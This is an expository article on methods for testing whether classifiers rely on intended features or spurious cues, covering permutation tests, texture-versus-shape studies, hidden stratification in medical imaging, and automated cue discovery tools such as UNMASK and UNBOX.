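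Altered inputs can mislead a tester. Suppose half the people in a data set are 150 cm tall and weigh 45 to 55 kg, and the other half are 190 cm tall and weigh 85 to 95 kg. A classifier predicts whether each person can reach a high shelf, and only the taller half can. It is right about everyone, and changing a person's weight within the range for their height never changes its answer.

Shuffling the weights leaves half the people with a weight that is normal for their height. The other half now have combinations such as 150 cm and 90 kg, which the classifier has never received. If it gets half of these wrong, its accuracy falls to ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. The tester might conclude that the classifier uses weight to decide who can reach the shelf, although weight makes no difference to its answer for anyone in the original data.

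Whether those errors matter depends on who uses the classifier. Short, heavy people exist, so a shop that serves them should care about the 75%. Cows sometimes stand in deserts too, but few users will photograph a whale in a living room.

Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula to test whether ordinary learning methods make such errors. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and the first five features had equal weights. When all features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling made small neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees, appear to depend more on these two than on the other three with the same weight. The pair often ranked above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. The ranking stayed correct for linear models because they apply the same straight-line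 relationship everywhere, including where they have no data.

### Resampling and retraining

Hooker and Mentch recommend methods that avoid impossible combinations, as do Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of the 2026 paper, had earlier helped develop the "switched" loss, which does not exclude such combinations.

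In conditional resampling, the tester draws the new value from examples that match on the other features. In the earlier notation, I′ comes from the distribution of I given S instead of from all the data. For example, a person 150 cm tall gets a new weight between 45 and 55 kg, and the height-based classifier scores 100%.

However, a classifier that ignores height and answers "can reach" for anyone over 70 kg also scores 100%. The same problem arises with conditional resampling whenever S determines the label. S, I′ and Y then have the same joint distribution as S, I and Y, so every classifier keeps its standard accuracy, however heavily it relies on I. Conditional resampling avoids strange inputs by keeping the correlation that counterexamples are meant to break.

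Conditional resampling is still useful for counting changed answers. If a classifier changes its answer when a short person's weight moves from 46 to 54 kg, it uses information about weight that height does not supply. Measuring this requires knowing how weight varies at each height, which is easy in a simulation. The equivalent is hard to know when S is a cow and I is everything around it.

Retraining without a feature works like a partial-input baseline, except that the tester compares the new model's accuracy with the original's instead of with chance. This tests whether the feature is needed to predict the label from the available data. In the height and weight example, leaving out either feature doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other is enough. Leaving out both reduces it to 50%. Hooker and Mentch note that retraining and resampling both lower the apparent importance of correlated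 features, and suggest removing such features in pairs as well as one at a time.

| Test | Height-based classifier | Weight-based classifier | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle weight among everyone | 75% | 50% | How the classifier behaves when weight no longer goes with height |
| Resample weight among people of the same height | 100% | 100% | Whether the classifier uses what weight adds to height |
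| Retrain without weight | 100% | 100% | Whether accurate prediction requires weight |

The choice of test can also change the result on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests to predict hourly bicycle hire from 14 features. Temperature appeared important when they shuffled its values without retraining the model, but quite unimportant when they retrained the model on the shuffled values. Other features, such as the season, probably supplied much of the same information.

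### Answers that depend on the starting weights

When a tester removes part of an input, the classifier still produces an output, which may have little to do with what it learned. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with a network that learns whether single words are positive or negative. The tester removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder symbol. Because the symbol never appeared in the training data, the network's output for it depends largely on the random numbers used to start training and on the model's prior, meaning the output its design and settings would produce without data. Two networks that had learned the same thing about every word could give different outputs for the symbol, and a tester would draw different conclusions about which words mattered.

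Hase and colleagues object that people read the result of such a test as a description of what the network learned from data, when it partly reflects arbitrary details of how the network was built. This differs from the more common complaint that nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. They reply that the cause is clear for a single trained network, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed.

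The researchers compared five ways of removing words, using ten copies of each of two language models, trained from different random seeds. The models classified the sentiment of film-review sentences or the relation between two sentences. Every method removed the same randomly chosen words, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The two methods that reduced accuracy least were hiding the words from the network's internal processing and replacing them with the placeholder. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when the words were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with the placeholder.

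Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging the answers regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the inputs are, but filled-in words can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning. If a model replaces "dull" with "good", for example, the classifier is right to answer "positive".

Their remedy was to train on such inputs too, by adding a copy of every training example with most of its words removed and its label unchanged. This improved accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods, but lowered standard accuracy by 0.7 points on average. Because the remedy produces a different classifier, a developer has to adopt it before deployment and cannot use it to examine an existing one. It could also encourage shortcuts, because it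 trains the network to guess the label from whatever words are left, including irrelevant ones.

### Texture and shape

The choice of alteration has mattered most clearly in the dispute over whether image networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first removed texture from the images. People recognised black silhouettes and line drawings much better than networks did, but the researchers acknowledged that this could be because the networks had been trained on photographs and never on drawings.

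They therefore built the test set of conflicting shapes and textures mentioned earlier, using a style-transfer program to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures into 1,280 images from 16 classes. They first checked that all four of their networks classified every original picture correctly. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

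Burgert and colleagues object that these images favour texture. The texture covers the background as well as the object, and it includes colour and fragments of shape. People answered by clicking icons showing each class's outline, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiment supports the point about the background. When they cut textures into the outline of an object and left the rest white, the networks still favoured texture, but less strongly.

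Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue at a time, by smoothing or shuffling 800 photographs. Shuffling a three-by-three grid disrupts the overall shape, and a six-by-six grid also disrupts the shapes of parts. Twenty people classified the same images after seeing each for a fifth of a second. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

| Classifier | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
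|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Burgert and colleagues inferred that the basic network depended heavily on local shape, and better training reduced that dependence. The exact figures depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Accepting the most probable answer instead raises the basic network's score on the six-by-six shuffle from 28% to 36% but doesn't change the overall pattern.

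This comparison assumes that smoothing and shuffling do equal damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise it. They described each image by a fixed set of simple statistics and calculated how well these separated the classes:

Separability = spread between classes / spread within classes

Damage = 1 − (separability after alteration / separability before)

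One study blurred images to remove texture and bent them with a warped grid to remove shape, each at many strengths. When the two changes damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. By this measure, the networks relied more on texture than on shape, which is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

The result may not have reversed because the damage was equalised. Four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring at a single representative setting of each alteration, with no matching. Their ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy on bent images, whereas Burgert and colleagues' two versions kept 28% and 62% on shuffled ones. Differences in training might explain some of this gap, but bending also keeps neighbouring parts of an object together, while shuffling separates them. Measures based on the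 position of edges are unreliable here. Both alterations score as highly destructive of shape on them, but the measures also fall sharply when the whole picture moves five pixels sideways. Blurring also removes some shape along with the texture.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, applied both designs to simple drawings, where the cues are easier to control. Networks learned to distinguish striped squares from dotted circles, so either shape or pattern was enough to tell them apart. When Kayyam swapped the patterns, the networks classified the drawings by pattern, and they also did better with the pattern alone than with the shape alone. Both designs gave the same result, but a small patch is enough to tell stripes from dots, whereas telling a circle from a square takes more of the outline. Kayyam argues that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but this task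 is too narrow to support that claim.

The conflict images show that standard networks classify by texture more often than people do when shape and texture disagree. It is less certain how much those networks depend on each cue in ordinary photographs, because the results depend on how shape is removed. *The Shape of Events* (2026) therefore reports both kinds of test, and describes its model as having a stronger preference for shape without concluding that it relies less on texture.

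### Controls

Four controls help a tester decide whether a change in accuracy comes from the feature or from the alteration.

| Control | What the tester does | Sign that the alteration is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Matched processing | Cuts, pastes or blanks in the same way but leaves the feature's information in place | Accuracy changes about as much as in the main test |
| Human accuracy | Asks people to classify the same altered inputs | People also do badly |
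| Several replacements | Replaces the feature in ways that have different side effects | The result changes with the method |
| Reference classifier | Tests a classifier known to use the intended feature | It also departs from the predicted accuracy |

Burgert and colleagues used matched processing to check whether their networks were reacting to the hard edges between shuffled squares. They copied these edges from a shuffled image onto the original and left the rest of the image unchanged. With an eight-by-eight grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy when only the edges were added and 7% after shuffling, so the edges alone reduced accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle. The version with modern training kept 55% and 34%, so the edges reduced its accuracy about two thirds as much. Burgert and colleagues point out that the edges also interrupt the object's contours, so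 some of their effect is a loss of shape.

People scored 76% on the six-by-six shuffle, so the images still contained enough information to recognise most objects, but the basic network failed to use it. Shuffling also lowered people's scores far more than smoothing did, which suggests that the two alterations were not equally severe.

Human answers raise some doubt about the conflict images. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in these images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. It rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture on new images that showed either a clear shape or a clear texture. On a separate scale where 0.5 means no preference, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the conflict images and 0.49 on the new ones. However, Kim and colleagues chose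 half their classes for distinctive shapes and half for distinctive textures, so a result near 0.5 may partly reflect that choice.

Using several replacements helps only if their side effects differ. Burgert and colleagues tried both shuffling and rotating the squares of the grid, and got similar results on most of their data sets. But both methods cut the image into squares and leave hard edges, so the classifiers may have been reacting to those edges in both cases.

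People's success on altered images shows that the information is present, but not that a network should be able to use it in an unfamiliar form. A reference classifier can test whether one is able to. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the class. They then tested it on images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. When the network gave either the shape or the texture label, it chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. A network of this kind could therefore recognise the shapes in those images.

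They also checked that the repainting had removed texture cues, using a network that can use evidence only from patches nine pixels wide. When they trained and tested it on ordinary photographs, the right class was among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time. On repainted photographs, that figure fell to 10.0%.

The shape-trained network had an advantage, however, because it had been trained on repainted images, although a different program had made them. Its success therefore does not rule out that the ordinary network failed partly because the conflict images were unfamiliar. A fairer comparison would use a network trained on unaltered photographs in which texture does not predict the class, so that the conflict images would be equally unfamiliar to both networks.

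## Cues and rules that the two tests cannot reach

A classifier can pass both tests without following the intended rule, even if everyone agrees on which features are irrelevant and the alterations have no side effects. Both proofs hold for any rule that uses only the salient part, even if it uses the wrong property of that part. A classifier can also pass because its cue is a combination of parts, because it compares inputs with stored examples, or because it makes mistakes only on a small group of inputs.

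### Cues inside the salient part

Both altered test sets keep or remove the salient part as a whole, so they cannot separate a cue inside it from the features that people care about. A network that counts white pixels therefore passes a test that randomises only the location of the stars and moons.

Medical images contain such cues too. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around a lung, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects the condition in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found drains in 80%. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with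 a drain and 0.77 for the untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones. It therefore seems to have recognised the drain as well as the disease.

Much of a chest drain appears over the lung in an X-ray. If a tester counted the lungs as salient, every counterexample would keep that part of the drain and every random example would remove it. A network that looked only for drains could then pass both tests. To detect this, the tester would have to class the drain as irrelevant and edit the image to add or remove it over the lungs, which requires someone to have thought of drains as a possible cue.

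### Cues in a combination of parts

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a cue that neither half of an input reveals. They took sentence pairs from natural language inference and added a meaningless code word to each premise and each hypothesis. The premise gets A, C or E, and the hypothesis gets B, D or F. The two code words together determine the label:

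| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and once in every column. If a classifier receives only A from the premise, the hypothesis could have B, D or F, each of which gives a different label. If it receives only D from the hypothesis, the premise could have A, C or E, and the label again differs for each. When the nine pairs are equally common, either code word alone gives an accuracy of one third, which is chance, and both together give 100%. In the most extreme version, the nine pairs are the entire dataset, so no partial-input baseline can beat chance.

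Suppose a classifier trained on full sentences uses only the code words. People regard both sentences as salient, so a tester who makes counterexamples would keep both and change something else, such as the formatting, and accuracy would stay at 100%. The tester could make random examples by shuffling the premises. The new premise would be equally likely to have A, C or E, so the pair of code words would indicate each label equally often, and accuracy would fall to one third. Shuffling the hypotheses would have the same effect.

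The intended rule predicts these results. They also resemble the low scores of Hu and colleagues' network after shuffling, which seemed to be a good sign for a task about how two sentences relate. But the code-word rule also depends on how the sentences are paired, though not on what they mean.

A tester who knew about the code words could show that the classifier relies on them by randomising just one, which would reduce its accuracy to one third without changing the right answers. But a search for single words that predict a label would not find the code words, because each occurs equally often with all three labels.

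Feng and colleagues looked for similar cues in SNLI, the collection based on image captions. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, and the full input gave 88.3%. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying," the hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment", but the model that also received the noun "camera" correctly predicted "contradiction". In similar training examples, a child was smiling at a camera.

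They regard the added noun as useless to people, so they count the gain as evidence of a cue. That is doubtful for some examples. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person might well take the noun as weak evidence about the scene, so some of the 4.5-point gain may come from legitimate information.

Filtering out the examples that partial-input models can solve does not guarantee that unintended cues are gone. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which receives the full input, then solved the dataset easily. It may have been good at the task, or it may have found cues that appear only in the full input.

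### Rules and stored examples

A classifier might also compare each new input with its training examples on every feature and choose the label of the most similar ones, without having a rule about any single feature. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalisation, as opposed to rule-based generalisation, which uses as few features as the data allow.

To distinguish rule-based from exemplar-based generalization, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) withhold one combination of features from training (*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*). In their illustration, green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner is trained without any green circles and then has to name one.

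| Training condition | Examples of "dax" | Examples of "fep" | Rule-based answer | Similarity-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamonds | Purple circles | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds | "dax" | "dax" |
| Partial exposure | Green diamonds | Purple diamonds and purple circles | "dax" | Either |

The cue-conflict condition measures which feature a learner prefers when both predict the label. The other two conditions differ only in the purple circles. For a rule-based learner these change nothing, since colour still explains every label. For a similarity-based learner, the green circle now shares its colour with one class and its shape with the other. The score is therefore a difference between two accuracies on the withheld combination:

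Reliance on similarity = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

The score was zero for a linear classifier, which can only learn a simple boundary, and high for a method that explicitly compares inputs with stored examples. Small neural networks scored in between.

Dasgupta and colleagues then trained a network to classify film reviews, using the word "film" as the feature that should not matter. The word appears in about half of all reviews, equally often in positive and negative ones. They withheld from training all reviews of one sentiment that contained "film". When no training review contained the word, the network classified 84% of the withheld reviews correctly. When the training data also included reviews of the opposite sentiment with "film", accuracy fell to 30.1%. The network could have classified the added reviews with the rule it learned without them, but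 it learned a different rule.

More data can therefore make a network worse on a missing combination. This also happened with photographs of faces, in which blond men are rare. A network trained to tell men from women classified 75.1% of blond men correctly when the researchers left blond women out of its training data, but 60.2% when they included blond women.

Partial exposure also creates a spurious correlation between "film" and the sentiment, but the strength of that correlation doesn't explain the drop by itself. Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on other mixtures with the same correlation, 0.58, and accuracy stayed close to the zero-shot level. However, in the mixture they report for the faces, a quarter of one class had the combination that partial exposure leaves out, so these networks were trained on it directly.

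Counterexamples would reveal the failure with "film", because shuffling the word among the reviews creates the missing combination. But they cannot show whether a classifier that passes has a rule. Suppose a classifier stores thousands of photographs of cows and camels, with both animals equally common on grass and on sand, and gives each new photograph the label of its nearest match. It has a close match for either animal on grass or sand. But the 2% of its photographs that show snow all contain camels, and it guesses at random when given a cow in snow.

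If the classifier's standard accuracy is 100%, its counterexample accuracy is 99.5%, because only 1% of the counterexamples show a cow in snow and it gets half of those wrong. Its random-example accuracy is 50.5%. 400 photographs are too few to distinguish either figure from the accuracy expected under the intended rule. A tester who counted changed answers would find about two. These would prove that the background has some influence, but they would be easy to dismiss, even though the classifier would get half the cows wrong in a snowy country.

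Whether a network relies on rules or similarity also depends on where it gets its information. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) by giving the partial-exposure test to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers that had learned the labels during training applied a rule to the missing combination. When the labelled examples were in the prompt instead, they chose the two labels equally often, as a similarity-based learner would. With examples in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion parameters was still partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was hardly rule-based.

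Transformers can even learn a rule where similarity gives the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next state of a row of cells, each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of the three cells consisting of itself and its two neighbours are on now. Changing any one of the three reverses the answer, so the patterns most similar to a given pattern all have the opposite answer. Gray never gave the networks the answer for one of the eight patterns, though a wrong guess spoiled their predictions for later steps. After short training, 8 of 80 networks had worked out the missing answer. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. This shows that such networks can do more than rely on similarity, but not that a particular large model does.

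### Small groups

An average gives little weight to rare inputs, such as the cows in snow. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a class contains groups that nobody has labelled and a classifier's accuracy differs between them. In one of their examples, a network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of them, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of all the fractures but nearly a third of those the network missed. The 90.0% is imprecise because there were only 38 subtle fractures.

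Both altered test sets can miss such groups, as they would miss the cows in snow. A tester who has labels for a group can report its results separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find groups that have no labels. Experts can list and label subgroups in advance, but they may leave out important ones. A person can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook rare ones. An algorithm can sort the images into clusters and flag those with many errors. On the pneumothorax images, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, clustering failed to separate the groups the researchers already knew about.

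Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, later used clustering on a larger scale to test a network that detects enlarged hearts. The network's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, race and other diagnoses, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups found by an algorithm. The lowest figure needs some caution because the algorithm used the network's own predictions to form the groups, and the worst group consisted of images that the network almost always classified as showing an enlarged heart. Sorting images by the network's predictions would produce some groups like this even without a hidden cause.

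Other differences remain unexplained. Two groups with similar recorded attributes, including tubes and other support devices, differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the network found. Clustering can also miss groups entirely. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to discard variation irrelevant to the task. A subtle difference in how a scanner recorded the images might therefore reduce accuracy without producing a separate cluster.

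### Explanations of what a classifier uses

A tester can only randomise a cue that someone has named. Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone could name every cue, because a person who could write down every necessary test could also write a program that solves the task by fixed rules. Researchers have therefore hoped that methods for explaining a classifier's answers would reveal cues that nobody suspects.

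In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this hope by planting cues in training images. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network faulty if its answer switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

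They then compared three types of explanation. Feature attribution marks the pixels that most influenced an answer. Concept activation measures how strongly a concept, such as "hospital tag", affects the prediction of a class. The user defines the concept with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most affected an answer.

When the researchers knew the cue and examined images that contained it, attribution and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less reliable for the blur. When they examined only images or concepts without the cue, as someone unaware of it would, no method reliably revealed that a network was faulty. Attribution also produced false alarms by marking the tag for networks that did not use it.

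The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers using these explanations. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups had been told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
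|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people who had not been told about cues somewhat more cautious about the faulty networks, but not enough to reject any. Only people who had been told about possible cues and were given concept activation gave a rating below the midpoint. Concept activation requires the user to supply the concept, so it has the same limitation as a counterexample. Training-point ranking produced the same median rating in every condition, so by this measure it did not help people tell faulty networks from normal ones.

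### Proposing text cues automatically

More recent systems use a language model to guess the cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes one for text classifiers, in which a language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern is written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so a computer can find exactly which texts contain it. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another.

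A pattern can predict the label without influencing the classifier, so UNMASK then builds counterexamples. One language model removes the pattern from a text while preserving its meaning, and a second checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, UNMASK counts the pattern as a cue the classifier uses. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

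On the inference dataset MNLI, the system started with 625 patterns and selected ten, including the already known patterns of word overlap and negation. The edits confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label failed for both models. It pairs "always" or a similar word in the premise with "never" or a similar word in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. But removing this pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing either of two patterns that passed. It occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

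In online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, UNMASK again selected ten patterns. They included words for six of the eight groups of people annotated in the dataset, but not "male" or "female". They also included insults such as "idiot", whose removal had the largest effect. Insults are arguably what make a comment toxic, so UNMASK can find features that a classifier uses but cannot decide which are spurious. In film reviews, it selected words such as "excellent", but none of those it could test passed the editing stage. The classifiers may still have used praise, because the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment and so probably replaced one expression of praise with another.

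UNMASK can detect only cues that a short piece of code can express, which excludes cues such as topic or writing style. It could detect a combination like A in the premise and B in the hypothesis, but only if the language model proposed that exact pair, because each code word alone would fail the statistical screening. A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. On one part of a collection for testing reward models, none of 95 candidates survived, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that either there was no surface cue or their patterns could not express it.

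### Describing image cues in words

For images, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs only a classifier's output probabilities. It starts with a vague description, which an image generator turns into a picture. The classifier gives the picture a probability for the class under study. One language model suggests how to change the description, another rewrites it, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. The system then uses the words that produced the highest probabilities to describe what the classifier responds to.

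For the class "snorkel", these pictures often showed water, waves or sea animals. For "space bar", scenes of typing were enough, whether or not the key was visible. A search found these pictures, but they otherwise work like random examples with the salient part erased, so they do not show that the scene would override a visible object.

UNBOX found "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds on the photographs of birds pasted onto land and water. An ordinarily trained network averaged 97.3% accuracy on these photographs, but only 62.6% on its worst combination of bird and background. Carnemolla and colleagues used the words to sort the training images into groups and trained a network to do well on every group, which raised accuracy on the worst combination to 88.6%. Training with the true group labels gave 89.9%, so the words were accurate enough to be useful. However, researchers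 had built this dataset around a known cue, and the search began with "a picture of a bird", so the result is weaker evidence that UNBOX can find cues nobody expects.

The system also has trouble with cues that are hard to put into words. Many ImageNet photographs of howler monkeys have a background of dense leaves with subtle textures and shapes. The classifier's probability barely changed when the language models reworded the description, and the search moved back and forth without settling on an answer.
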